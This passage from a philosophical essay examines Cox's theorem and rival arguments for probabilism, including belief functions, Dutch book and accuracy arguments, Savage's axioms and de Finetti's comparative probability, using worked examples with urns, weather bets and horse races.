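1. Give each of these rows a name, t₁, t₂ and t₃. By the second requirement, this doesn't change the plausibility of A.
2. A is now equivalent to "t₁ or t₂", and the premise says that exactly one of the three names is true. A and B can be defined from the names, so they can drop out. The plausibility of A therefore depends only on the fact that A is true in two of three rows.
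3. Add an unrelated premise that has k rows of its own. A is now true in 2k of 3k rows, and by the third requirement it is as plausible as before. So only the ratio matters.
4. By the fourth requirement, a larger ratio means a greater plausibility.

Plausibilities therefore have the same order as the fractions from 0 to 1. On the natural scale, the probability of a proposition is the number of rows in which it and the premise are both true, divided by the number in which the premise is true. In the example, A has probability 2/3. The laws of probability follow from counting rows.

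This theorem closes the gap in finite domains, but it gives every row equal weight. The statistician Glenn Shafer used the question of whether there is life around the star Sirius to argue that equal weights can't represent ignorance. If the premise contains no information, "there is life" is true in one of two rows and has probability 1/2. If the premise is that life requires planets, three rows remain: planets with life, planets without life, and no planets. The probability of life falls to 1/3. Van Horn had answered in 2003 that the two calculations don't contradict each other because they use different information. That is correct, but it is hard to believe that such weak information justifies a probability of exactly 1/3.

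Carnap rejected equal weights because they seemed to make learning from experience impossible. If nothing in the premise connects different swans, the next swan has probability 1/2 of being white even after a thousand white ones. Van Horn replies that whatever connects the swans belongs in the premise. In a small version of Van Horn's construction, each swan is in one of two hidden states, and exactly one of three hypotheses is true: swans are white in neither state, in the first state only, or in both. For two swans, this gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 rows of equal weight. The first swan is white in six rows and both swans are white in five, so seeing one white swan raises the probability that the next is white from 1/2 to 5/6.

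Hidden states can produce any probability that is a fraction. A woman with credence 7/10 in rain can say there are ten hidden states and that it rains in seven of them. But unless she has information about such states, she is only restating the credence they are supposed to justify.

Van Horn's conclusion is also much stronger than probabilism, which allows people with the same evidence to have different credences. Van Horn's theorem requires them to have the same credence in every proposition, so someone who thinks a die is loaded must have further information that they can state as a premise. Van Horn leaves open whether all relevant information can be stated this way, or whether some of it is only a tendency for propositions to be true together.

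## Should a rational believer accept Cox's premises?

Cox's theorem is valid given the density assumption or another repair. If no change of scale turns a person's credences into probabilities, then her credences violate at least one premise. Whether that makes her irrational depends on whether rationality requires the premises. Besides the repair, the premises are that plausibilities are real numbers, that the plausibility of A determines the plausibility of "not A", that the plausibilities of B and of A given B together determine the plausibility of "A and B", and that logically equivalent propositions are equally plausible.

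### Comparing life near Sirius with a playing card

Van Horn defends using real numbers for plausibility by arguing that people already use them for time, distance, temperature and any other magnitude. But this assumes that plausibility is a single magnitude. A chair's position in a room, by contrast, takes more than one number to describe, and it makes no sense to call one position greater than another.

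If every proposition has a number for its plausibility, any two propositions are comparable, meaning that either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible. Suppose a woman can't say whether it is more plausible that there is life around Sirius or that the top card of a shuffled pack is a heart. If she found these equally plausible, she would have to find life around Sirius slightly less plausible than the card being a heart or the ace of spades, since that covers 14 cards instead of 13. If she still can't rank them, she didn't find life and a heart equally plausible, and the two are incomparable for her.

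Jaynes defended comparability on pragmatic grounds. One pragmatic defence is that decisions force a comparison. If the woman can win a prize by betting either that there is life around Sirius or that the card is a heart, she has to choose. But she could choose without having a view about which is more plausible, as people do when they toss a coin to settle a hard question.

A believer who doesn't compare the plausibility of every pair of propositions could make a series of choices that leaves her worse off. Suppose she holds a ticket that wins on a heart or the ace of spades. She swaps it for a ticket that wins if there is life around Sirius, and later swaps that for a ticket that wins only on a heart. She has lost the chance to win on the ace of spades and gained nothing in return. But she can avoid this by never accepting a ticket that is plainly worse than one she has already given up.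 That rule doesn't require her to decide how plausible life around Sirius is, so the need to act is not a conclusive reason to compare every pair.

A set of probability functions could represent her beliefs instead. She then finds A more plausible than B only if every function in the set gives A a higher probability. If some functions give life around Sirius a probability of 1/1,000 and others give it 1/2, she can't rank it against either set of cards.

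### One number for a proposition and its negation

Shafer objects to Cox's premise that a person's degree of belief in A determines her degree of belief in "not A". The premise looks harmless because A and "not A" are the two possible answers to one question. But Shafer argues that a person's degree of belief in A doesn't show how much she doubts A, since she may have little belief in it either because the evidence is against it or because she has hardly any evidence.

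Dempster-Shafer theory, which Shafer developed in a 1976 book from work by the statistician Arthur Dempster, separates these cases. A person distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities, according to her evidence. She doesn't have to divide the weight on a set among its members. Her belief in a proposition is the total weight on the sets that guarantee it.

For example, suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 70 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and someone is about to draw a ball. The evidence supports a weight of 0.3 on "red" and 0.7 on "black or yellow", but gives no reason to divide the 0.7 between black and yellow.

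| Proposition | Belief in it | Belief in its negation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Black | 0 | 0.3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0.3 |
| A contradiction | 0 | 1 |

"Black" and a contradiction both get belief 0, but their negations get 0.3 and 1. Cox's function S would have to map 0 to both 0.3 and 1, so no such function exists. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) describes the distinction between uncertainty about a proposition and uncertainty about its negation as "the very purpose of belief functions". Advocates of belief functions therefore can't accept Cox's premise as common sense.

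Some versions of the theorem do not use S. *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009) works with "and" and "or" instead. In a version by Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin, when A and B exclude each other, the plausibility of "A or B" depends only on the plausibilities of A and B. The beliefs about the urn violate this premise too. "Black" and "yellow" each have belief 0, and "black or yellow" has belief 0.7. "Black" and a contradiction also each have belief 0, but "black or a contradiction" has belief 0. The dispute is therefore about whether one number per proposition is enough, not about negation in particular.

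Van Horn agrees that the premise about negation and the single number go together, but answers that probabilities can represent ignorance too. A probabilist can spread her credence over the 71 possible numbers of black balls, from 0 to 70. If she treats them all as equally likely, her credence in black is 0.35, just as it would be if she knew that there were 35 black balls. The two cases differ in how she responds to evidence. If she draws a black ball and puts it back, her credence that the next ball is black rises to 0.47, whereas it would stay at 0.35 if she knew that there were 35.

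However, she could also have expressed her ignorance by treating each of the 70 balls as equally likely to be black or yellow, independently of the others. Her credence in black would again start at 0.35, but after one black ball it would rise only to about 0.355. Both methods treat black and yellow alike, and nothing she knows favours one over the other. Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance to agree on one, but doubts that this is a serious obstacle, since more and more scientists use Bayesian methods. Van Horn adds that a single number is the simplest option and lets people choose the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of its results, weighted by their probabilities). These are good reasons to use probabilities, but they don't show that it is irrational to decline to pick a number for black.

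### Does a cough count against health?

In May 1999, Philippe Smets, who had developed his own version of Shafer's theory, used a medical example on an email list to object to the premise about negation. A man's cough slightly supports the hypothesis that he has lung cancer, but Smets did not think the cough should reduce one's belief that he doesn't.

Van Horn replied that this conflicts with deductive logic. Exactly one of A and "not A" is true, so evidence for one is evidence against the other, and anyone who became certain of A would have to reject "not A".

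Kathryn Laskey, who was not an advocate of belief functions, explained how Smets could avoid a contradiction. A doctor might start with belief 0.000001 that a patient has lung cancer and 0.95 that he doesn't, and leave 0.049999 uncommitted. After the cough, belief in cancer could rise to 0.00001 and the uncommitted part fall to 0.04999, while belief in its absence stayed at 0.95. If a test later proved that the patient had cancer, belief in its absence would fall to 0, as logic requires.

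Laskey was right that logic alone doesn't support the premise. Before anyone has proved or disproved a proposition, neither it nor its negation follows from what people know, and logic doesn't require their measures of proof to add up to 1. In June, Van Horn accepted that they had been using "degree of belief" for different concepts, and asked what problem the second number solved. In the urn example, it shows how much of the evidence bears on black at all. A probabilist can express something similar through the change from 0.35 to 0.47, but only after choosing initial credences for the 71 possibilities.

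### Is the rule for "and" any safer?

Tribus thought that tests on extreme cases ruled out every option except Cox's for what the plausibility of "A and B" depends on. Van Horn agrees that such tests rule out most of the alternatives. For example, the plausibility of "A and B" can't depend only on the plausibility of A given B and the plausibility of B given A. If A and B are the same proposition, each is certain given the other, so every proposition would have the same plausibility.

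In Van Horn's view, four combinations of plausibilities pass the tests for determining the plausibility of "A and B". All four include the plausibilities of B and of A given B, and three include something else. Van Horn admits that there is "no completely compelling reason" to choose one of the four, and prefers the simplest. Jaynes had a better argument for that choice. If B is false, "A and B" is false whether or not A is true, so A matters only when B is true, and the plausibility of A given B already covers that case.

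Belief functions also violate this premise, because they have their own rule for taking in new evidence. *Statistical evidence and belief functions* describes how Shafer replaced Bayes's rule with Dempster's rule for combining evidence. If the woman learns that the ball is not yellow, Dempster's rule moves the weight on "black or yellow" to "black", so her belief in black rises from 0 to 0.7.

1. Her belief in "not yellow" was 0.3 before she learned it.
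2. Her belief in black given "not yellow" is 0.7, and her belief in "black and not yellow" was 0. So F(0.7, 0.3) = 0.
3. Her belief in red given "not yellow" is 0.3, and her belief in "red and not yellow" was also 0.3. So F(0.3, 0.3) = 0.3.

F gives a smaller output for a larger input, which violates Cox's premise that F is increasing. That premise seems more reasonable here than Dempster's rule. A belief of 0.7 in black would be right if all 70 balls were black, but if none were, the ball would have to be red.

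Laskey had doubts about Dempster's rule, but also found that other rules tend to give ranges that are too wide. The urn shows how this can happen. If the woman applies the ordinary rule for conditional probability to each possible number of black balls, the probability of black still ranges from 0 to 0.7 after she learns that the ball is not yellow. The probability of red was exactly 0.3 and now ranges from 0.3 to 1, so learning something relevant has made her beliefs less definite.

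Laskey remained open to a good argument for Dempster's rule, and Shafer (2010) offers one in *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief*. On his interpretation, to state degrees of belief is to judge that no strategy for betting at the corresponding odds will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. Shafer's defence requires people to accept this less familiar interpretation, because the more familiar one, on which a person offers to bet at those odds herself, doesn't work for Dempster-Shafer beliefs.

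### The law of excluded middle

Cox's remaining premise, that equivalent propositions are equally plausible, depends on which propositions are equivalent. Cox used classical logic, which includes the law of excluded middle, that "A or not A" is always true. Colyvan (2004), in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, examines these logical assumptions and concludes that the theorem does not show probability to be the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

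Vague statements are one case where this matters. Suppose a woman has measured Jim at five feet eleven inches. She may still be unwilling to call him either tall or not tall. Probabilism requires her credences in "Jim is tall" and "Jim is not tall" to add up to 1, although there may be nothing left for her to find out. Van Horn replies that the theorem is about uncertainty, not degrees of truth, and applies only to statements that are definitely true or false. He suggests replacing "Jim is tall" with a statement such as "Mary said that Jim is tall". This protects the theorem by narrowing what it covers, but it leaves out the original question of whether Jim is tall.

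Another case is intuitionistic logic, in which excluded middle is not a law. A commenter on the blog post *Probability theory does not extend logic* uses this logic to argue that Jaynes misinterpreted the theorem. One can think of intuitionistic logic as a logic of what measurements could verify. Let A be "the needle is not exactly at zero". If A is true, a precise enough measurement can verify it. But no measurement can verify that the needle is exactly at zero, so on this reading "not A" is equivalent to a contradiction. Suppose a woman has credence 0.8 that a measurement could verify A. Her credence in "not A" is 0, and so is her credence in the negation of a certainty. S therefore turns both 0.8 and 1 into 0, and applying S again can't recover both numbers. Cox's proof requires S(S(x)) = x, so the proof fails here.

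The alternative to Cox's conclusion in this case is still a kind of probability. *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson 2003) generalises the laws of probability so that each logic has its own class of probability functions. In the intuitionistic version, the credences in A and "not A" add up to the credence in "A or not A", which can be less than 1 and is 0.8 for the needle.

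Shafer's objection differs from Weatherson's, whose intuitionistic probabilities keep addition but give up excluded middle. Advocates of belief functions accept excluded middle, as Laskey pointed out, but they give up addition. In the urn example, "black or not black" has belief 1, although the beliefs in "black" and "not black" add up to only 0.3.

Colyvan's objection makes little difference to beliefs about dice, elections or who stole a painting, where few people doubt classical logic. It matters more for uncertainty about logic itself. Hjortland (2019) counts Colyvan among the philosophers who think evidence can lead people to revise logic, and quotes W. V. Quine's remark that some had proposed giving up excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics. A person who takes such proposals seriously might want to give slightly less than full credence to "p or not p". But the laws of probability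 require a credence of exactly 1, as a review of David Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place* notes. Van Horn's 2017 theorem does without numbers, comparability and the function S, but it still assumes classical logic, so it does not allow the lower credence either.

### From rescaled probabilities to probabilities

Even if a person accepts every premise, the theorem shows only that a change of scale turns her credences into probabilities. Probabilism is the stronger claim that her credences should already be probabilities. Van Horn regards the difference as harmless because the change of scale is reversible and so loses no information.

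This is right if the numbers only represent which propositions are more plausible and how they combine. The choice of scale is then a convention, and probabilism should be only the claim that rational credences can be expressed as probabilities.

The scale is no longer a convention if the numbers are also used for something else, such as pricing bets. Suppose a woman records the squares of probabilities, writing 0.36 for A and 0.16 for "not A". One ticket pays $100 if A is true and another pays $100 if it is false. If she values each ticket by multiplying $100 by her own number, she will sell both for $52, although the pair is certain to pay $100. If she takes square roots first, she values them at $60 and $40 and avoids the loss. Betting arguments for probabilism start from cases like this, but they need premises about decisions, which Cox's theorem does not contain.

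Another way to fix the scale is to require that credences match known proportions. If a woman knows that 30 of 100 balls are red and has no other relevant information, her credence in red should be 0.3, not 0.09. Together with Cox's premises and Jaynes's requirement that she treat the balls alike, this requirement fixes the credence that corresponds to each fraction. Her other credences must fit between these, so all her credences are probabilities. Many people would accept this extra premise, but it is a substantial claim about credence and does not follow from the theorem.

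### A norm or a description?

Cox's theorem is a conditional, so its conclusion is a norm only if its premises are norms too. The premises are false as a description of people. Nobody recognises every logical equivalence, and people often find one of two equivalent statements more plausible than the other. They also sometimes judge "A and B" more plausible than A alone.

If the premises are norms, each needs a reason why people *ought* to follow it. Van Horn introduces them as properties "one might desire of any system of plausible reasoning", which supports recommending them to anyone who wants such a system. *Cox's Theorem*, a page on the Alignment Forum, calls the theorem an argument for probability as "a normative theory of reasoning". This stronger claim requires showing that people who don't want the properties are making a mistake. It is plausible that someone who rejects the premise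 about equivalent propositions is mistaken, at least when they can see that the propositions are equivalent. It is much less plausible that someone who rejects the premise that every belief has a number is mistaken. The theorem therefore makes a good case that people who give every proposition a number should make those numbers fit the laws of probability on some scale, but a much weaker case that everyone should have the numbers.

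In the 1999 discussion, Snow complained that later writers had misread Cox as obliging people to represent their beliefs by a single probability distribution. Van Horn answered that ideas must be judged on their own merits, whatever Cox thought. That is fair, but the case for such an obligation is incomplete when judged that way.

The philosopher John Norton argues more generally in *Not Bayes* that attempts to justify probabilities, including Cox's and Jaynes's, are circular because their assumptions already contain the laws of probability. In one sense the premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion, so this is a defect only if nobody would accept the premises without already accepting the conclusion. Advocates of belief functions reject the premise about negation for much the same reason that they reject the sum rule, so the derivation gives them no new reason to change their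 minds. But someone could accept that the plausibility of A determines that of "not A" without realizing that the two must add up to 1 on some scale, and she would learn this from the proof.

Someone who rejects one of Cox's premises can still use probabilities. Many people who use them for their beliefs were never persuaded by Cox's theorem. They use them because probabilities show how opinions about related propositions should fit together and because they know of no better general method. Finding a flaw in the theorem would not give them a better method; a critic would need to show that another way of representing uncertainty gives better results on a realistic problem. This is a sensible defence of probability as a tool, and it allows people to use something else where that works better.

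### Changing one's mind

The product rule relates credences on a given body of information, but it doesn't obviously determine what to believe after learning something new. Suppose that on Monday a woman has credence 0.75 in rain given a wet street. On Tuesday she learns that the street is wet, and her credences become 0.2 in rain and 0.8 in no rain. Her credences obey the laws of probability on both days. To criticise the change, one needs a further rule, usually called conditionalisation: after learning B and nothing else, one's new credence in A should equal one's old credence in A given B.

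Jaynes and Van Horn build this rule into the meaning of "A given B", so for them her credence on Tuesday should be 0.75. But this assumes that the same information always justifies the same credence, which probabilism does not require. If she realises on Tuesday that she forgot about street cleaning when she formed her conditional credence on Monday, it would be stubborn to keep to 0.75.

Conditionalisation also requires her to identify exactly what she has learned. Suppose she knows that the urn holds 30 red, 35 black and 35 yellow balls. A friend draws one, looks at it and tells her that it is not yellow. If she conditionalises on "the ball is not yellow", her credence in red rises from 0.3 to 30/65, or about 0.46. But suppose she knows that her friend always truthfully says either "not black" or "not yellow", and tosses a coin to choose between them if the ball is red. What she has learned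 is that her friend said "not yellow":

1. The probability that the ball is red and her friend says this is 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15.
2. The probability that it is black and her friend says this is 0.35, since "not black" would be false.
3. Her credence in red should therefore be 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35), which is still 0.3.

Both calculations follow the product rule. Cox's theorem provides the rule but doesn't determine which proposition she should apply it to.

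## Do the other arguments for probabilism add up to convergence?

Cox's theorem is one of several derivations of the laws of probability. Others start from betting, the accuracy of credences, preferences, or judgements about which of two propositions is more likely. A probabilist could argue that the agreement among these derivations supports probabilism, much as the agreement among Turing's, Church's and Gödel's definitions supports the Church-Turing thesis.

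### A sure loss on the weather

Suppose a woman has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't. A bet on rain pays one dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. If her credence is also the price she thinks fair, she will pay 60 cents for this bet and 60 cents for a similar bet on no rain. The two bets cost her $1.20 and return $1.00 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

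The Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, and people still disagree about what he meant to show. Bruno de Finetti proved the general theorem in 1931, and *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) proves it using little more than school mathematics. Suppose someone names a price for a one-dollar bet on each of finitely many propositions, and will buy or sell any number of these bets at those prices. If the prices break the laws of probability, some combination of bets makes her lose money whatever happens.

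For example, she breaks the sum rule if A and B cannot both be true and her prices are 30 cents for A, 30 cents for B and 50 cents for "A or B". She buys the first two bets for 60 cents and sells the third for 50. Whatever she wins on the first two she has to pay out on the third, so she loses 10 cents in every case.

The converse also holds. If her prices are probabilities, no combination of bets at those prices will always lose her money. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that this follows easily from considering expectations. Each bet has an expected gain of zero by her own credences, so any combination of them does too, but a combination that always lost money would have a negative expected gain.

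The contested premise is that a person's credence in a proposition fixes the price she should pay for a bet on it. Brian Hedden argued in 2013 that she should instead pay whatever maximises her expected utility, which can be a different amount. If the woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 buys the bet on rain for x dollars, her expected gain is

0.6 × (1 − x) + 0.6 × (−x) = 0.6 − 1.2x.

This is positive only if x is below 0.5. So she would pay at most 50 cents for each bet, and the pair would cost her no more than the dollar it returns. Her credences still break the laws of probability, but they no longer lead to a loss.

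Pettigrew (2019), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, suggests that both ways of setting a price might be permissible. The woman would then be allowed to pay 60 cents for each bet, so her credences would permit a sure loss without requiring one. That still looks like a defect, but the argument now needs the premise that rational credences never permit a sure loss.

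### Closer to the truth in every case

A different argument concerns only how close credences are to the truth. A true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and a credence's inaccuracy is the square of its distance from that number. If it rains, the woman's total inaccuracy is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it doesn't rain, the two terms swap and the total is still 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. So even without knowing anything about the weather, she can see that those credences are certain to be more accurate than hers.

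James Joyce generalised this in 1998 by listing conditions that a measure of inaccuracy should satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, if a set of credences are not probabilities, then on any such measure some set of probabilities is closer to the truth in every possible case.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) proves that, for a class of accuracy measures, credences are probabilities exactly when no other credences are certain to be more accurate. These measures are continuous, add up the scores of separate propositions, and are strictly proper. Philosophers now usually assume strict propriety, which means that anyone whose credences are probabilities expects those credences to be more accurate than any others.

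Squared error is strictly proper. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain expects a credence of x in rain to have a squared error of 0.6 × (1 − x)² + 0.4 × x², which is smallest when x is 0.6. Plain distance from the truth is not strictly proper. She would expect an error of 0.6 × (1 − x) + 0.4 × x, or 0.6 − 0.2x, which is smallest when x is 1, so she would expect to do best by becoming certain of rain. The choice of measure is the contested premise, because the idea of being close to the truth doesn't determine whether to square the distance.

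### From preferences to probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from choices in 1954. His theorem concerns preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The derivation goes roughly as follows:

1. If a woman would rather have a prize conditional on A than the same prize conditional on B, she finds A more likely than B.
2. Axioms about her preferences ensure that these comparisons are complete, transitive and unaffected by adding the same exclusive proposition to both sides.
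3. A further axiom requires that she can divide the possible states into events as unlikely as one wishes. This makes exactly one probability function fit her comparisons.
4. There is also a scale of utility on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler note in *Cognitive Foundations of Probability* that Bayesians value such results because preferences are in principle observable. An observer could work out the woman's probabilities from her choices without asking her for numbers.

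The best-known objection concerns Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome should not affect which act a person prefers. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on red rather than black, because they know how many balls are red. They also prefer to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. In each pair, both bets have the same result if the ball is yellow, so the principle requires anyone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" as well. No probabilities fit these choices, since red would have to be both more and less likely than black. A defender of Savage has to call these choices a mistake, although the people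 who make them can explain their reasons clearly and often keep to them after hearing the principle.

### Five horses

De Finetti also tried to derive probabilities from comparisons alone, without bets or preferences. As van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, present them, he proposed five conditions:

1. A certainty is more likely than a contradiction.
2. Every proposition is at least as likely as a contradiction.
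3. Of any two propositions, at least one is at least as likely as the other.
4. If X is at least as likely as Y, and Y is at least as likely as Z, then X is at least as likely as Z.
5. If Z excludes both X and Y, then X is at least as likely as Y exactly when "X or Z" is at least as likely as "Y or Z".

De Finetti conjectured that whenever comparisons meet these conditions, some probability function gives the same order. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five outcomes.

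Suppose exactly one of five horses, a, b, c, d and e, will win a race. A woman gives them weights of 3, 4, 7, 6 and 8, and compares any two groups of horses by their total weights. Apart from horses that belong to both groups, which make no difference, there are exactly four ties. She breaks them as follows:

| She finds this less likely | than this | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| c wins | a or b wins | 7 |
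| b or d wins | a or c wins | 10 |
| a or e wins | b or c wins | 11 |
| a, b or c wins | d or e wins | 14 |

Her comparisons meet all five conditions. She could violate the fourth only if two of these judgements formed a chain, and no two do, even after she adds the same horses to both sides. But no probability function agrees with all four judgements. If one did, the probabilities in the left-hand column would add up to less than those in the right-hand column, but both columns add up to 2p(a) + 2p(b) + 2p(c) + p(d) + p(e).

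The gap resembles the one in Cox's argument for finite domains. For comparisons, it first appears with five outcomes. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) reports that with five outcomes, there is always a probability function that reverses no strict comparison, though it may treat some as ties. With six outcomes, there may be no such function.

Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, explains that de Finetti avoided the problem and proved the result he wanted by assuming that the believer can also consider any number of equally likely events that together cover every possibility. Tossing five fair coins, for example, gives 32 such events. If the believer finds a horse's victory more likely than one of these outcomes but less likely than two of them together, its probability lies between 1/32 and 2/32, and more coins narrow the range. The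 woman in the example would have to revise one of her comparisons to add the coins and still meet all five conditions.

The other repair strengthens the fifth condition. Dana Scott's 1964 version applies to two equally long lists of propositions that are certain to contain the same number of truths. If a person finds each proposition on one list at least as likely as its partner on the other, she must find the two propositions in every pair equally likely. The columns of the table are two such lists, because each contains two truths if a, b or c wins and one if d or e wins. Her four strict comparisons therefore violate Scott's condition.

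Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, defends the condition on the grounds that the two lists are guaranteed equally many truths, so one cannot be more plausible throughout. This argument is persuasive once someone has seen the lists, but the condition is much harder to apply than de Finetti's. *Comparative Probabilities* and *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) both present it as a condition on lists of every length, so it is an infinite series of requirements. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, reports a result of Peter Fishburn's which implies that, for 100 horses, some ranking violates the condition only through sets of at least 99 different comparisons, a violation nobody would notice by reflecting on what "more likely" means.

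Bets can support Scott's condition, but only with a further assumption. Suppose the woman holds a ticket on each group in the left-hand column and swaps each for its partner on the right. The new tickets pay exactly as much in total as the old ones, so she loses nothing from the swaps alone. Slinko therefore notes that avoiding a guaranteed loss doesn't ensure that comparisons fit a probability function. But if she pays even a cent for each swap because she thinks the new ticket is better, she loses four cents whatever happens.

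Betting and accuracy arguments agree about numerical credences but not about comparisons. *Comparative Learning* reports that Thomas Icard used exploitation of this kind in 2016 to argue that comparisons should always fit a probability function, whereas Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy's 2014 argument from accuracy supports only significantly weaker requirements.

### Hájek's reversals

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that several arguments for probabilism have mirror images that seem to support the opposite conclusion. The woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 considers 60 cents a fair price for each bet, so she should be as willing to sell as to buy. If she sells both, she receives $1.20 and pays out $1.00, a sure gain of 20 cents. In general, if a set of bets at someone's fair prices guarantees her a loss, taking the other side of every bet guarantees her a gain. Someone whose credences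 are probabilities faces neither a sure loss nor a sure gain at her fair prices. If the sure loss is a reason not to break the laws of probability, the sure gain seems to be a reason to break them.

Hájek also supplied the reply that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A man with credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would buy both bets for 40 cents each and make a sure gain of 20 cents. He still would not accept a sure loss, because no combination of bets he considers fair or favourable can have a negative expected gain. Once favourable bets count, everyone can make sure gains, but only people whose credences break the laws of probability are open to sure losses. This is a good reply, but it does not support the premise about credences and prices.

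Joyce's 1998 proof for the accuracy argument showed that any credences that aren't probabilities are beaten by some probabilities, meaning that those probabilities are certain to be more accurate. Hájek objects that the proof did not rule out probabilities being beaten by other credences too. If they always were, being beaten would be no reason to prefer one kind to the other. This can happen on some measures of inaccuracy. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win, and compare three people, each equally confident in all three horses. The table shows each person's total inaccuracy, which is the same whichever horse wins.

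| Measure | 1/3 in each horse | 0 in each horse | 0.4 in each horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Squared distance | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Cubed distance | 0.370 | 1.000 | 0.344 |

The probabilities do best only when we measure by squared distance. With plain distance, it is better to give no credence to any horse, although one is certain to win. With cubed distance, it is better to have credences that add up to 1.2.

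The theorem of Predd and colleagues answers Hájek for strictly proper measures, which exclude plain and cubed distance. But the definition of a strictly proper measure already gives probabilities a special status, because it requires every set of probabilities to have the best expected accuracy when those same probabilities are used to calculate the expectation. Joyce defended something like this requirement in 2009 by arguing that any probabilities could be the right credences for someone who knew the chances. For example, someone who knows that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads should have credence 0.6 in heads, and a good measure should not give her a reason to adopt a different credence. This is reasonable, but a critic who doubts that probabilities are the right credences when the chances are unknown will find the argument less persuasive than the simple calculation about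 rain suggests.

Savage's theorem shows that a person with suitable preferences behaves *as if* she had probabilities and maximised expected utility. Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that she also behaves as if she had credences that are not probabilities and followed a different rule. For example, the woman who records the squares of her probabilities makes the same choices if she takes square roots before each decision. One can reply that credences only represent preferences or comparisons, but then probabilities are just a convenient scale, much as in Cox's theorem, and using another scale is no mistake.

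### How independent are the derivations?

The table lists what each argument needs. All five also assume classical logic, because they take for granted that exactly one of "rain" and "no rain" is true.

| Argument | Precision it assumes | Main premise behind the sum rule | Further contested premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox's theorem | One number for each proposition | One function for "not" and one for "and" | A rich domain, or another repair |
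| Betting | One price for both buying and selling | Bets acceptable separately are acceptable together | Credences fix prices |
| Accuracy | One number for each proposition | The measure is strictly proper | It is irrational to hold credences that others are certain to beat |
| Preference | Any two acts are comparable | The sure-thing principle | A rich domain |
| Comparative confidence | Any two propositions are comparable | Adding the same exclusive proposition to both sides changes nothing | A rich domain, or Scott's condition |

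Every argument assumes some version of the premise in the "precision" column. None of the five applies to a person who has no number for how likely rain is, no single price for a bet on it and no view about whether it is more likely than some other event. Savage's argument also contains most of the comparative argument, since it derives comparisons of likelihood from preferences and then has to derive numbers from those comparisons.

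The betting and accuracy arguments share their mathematics. The woman's credences can be plotted as the point (0.6, 0.6) on a graph. The two possible truths are (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain, and the points that obey the laws of probability lie on the straight line between them. The nearest of these to her credences is (0.5, 0.5). The accuracy argument is that this point is closer than hers to both ends of the line. The step from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) is equally long along both axes, which means that she will lose money if she buys equal numbers of the two bets. De Finetti knew of this connection. He gave both a betting criterion and a squared-error criterion, and showed that they allow the same credences. Scott's theorem relies on the same geometry, since its proof also separates two sets of points with a flat surface.

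These theorems agree because they share mathematics, and they would agree even if rational people often had no precise credences. The truth of probabilism therefore does not help to explain their agreement, though the shared mathematics is no objection to any of the proofs.

Several derivations can still be better than one, because a conclusion is true if even one of the arguments for it has true premises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five arguments independently has a 50 per cent chance of having only true premises. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 31/32, or about 97 per cent. Now suppose that the 50 per cent covers only the premises that differ, and that all five arguments also need one shared premise, which independently has a 40 per cent chance of being true. The chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.4 × 31/32, or about 39 per cent. Adding more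 arguments that need the same premise could never raise it above 40 per cent, so the number of arguments matters much less than it seems to, as it does with definitions that share a bias.

The people who devised the arguments also knew what conclusion they wanted. Turing worked without knowing Church's definition, but the laws of probability were centuries old when Ramsey, de Finetti, Cox and Savage derived them. When de Finetti's conditions proved too weak to yield probabilities, Kraft, Pratt, Seidenberg and Scott looked for stronger ones that would, and Paris did the same for Cox's. This is a legitimate way to find out what a theory requires. But researchers chose the final premises partly because they lead to probabilities, so the fact that they do is not further evidence for probabilism.

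### Rivals with their own derivations

Turing's definition has no serious rival for functions of whole numbers, but probabilism has several, and they have derivations of their own.

One of these uses a set of probability functions, which lets a person leave some propositions unranked but still constrains how she ranks others. Konek gives the example of a game-show contestant who thinks a car is more likely to be behind door a than door b, and behind b than c, and has no further views. The theory also requires her to consider "a or c" more likely than "b or c", because it is more likely under every probability function that fits her views.

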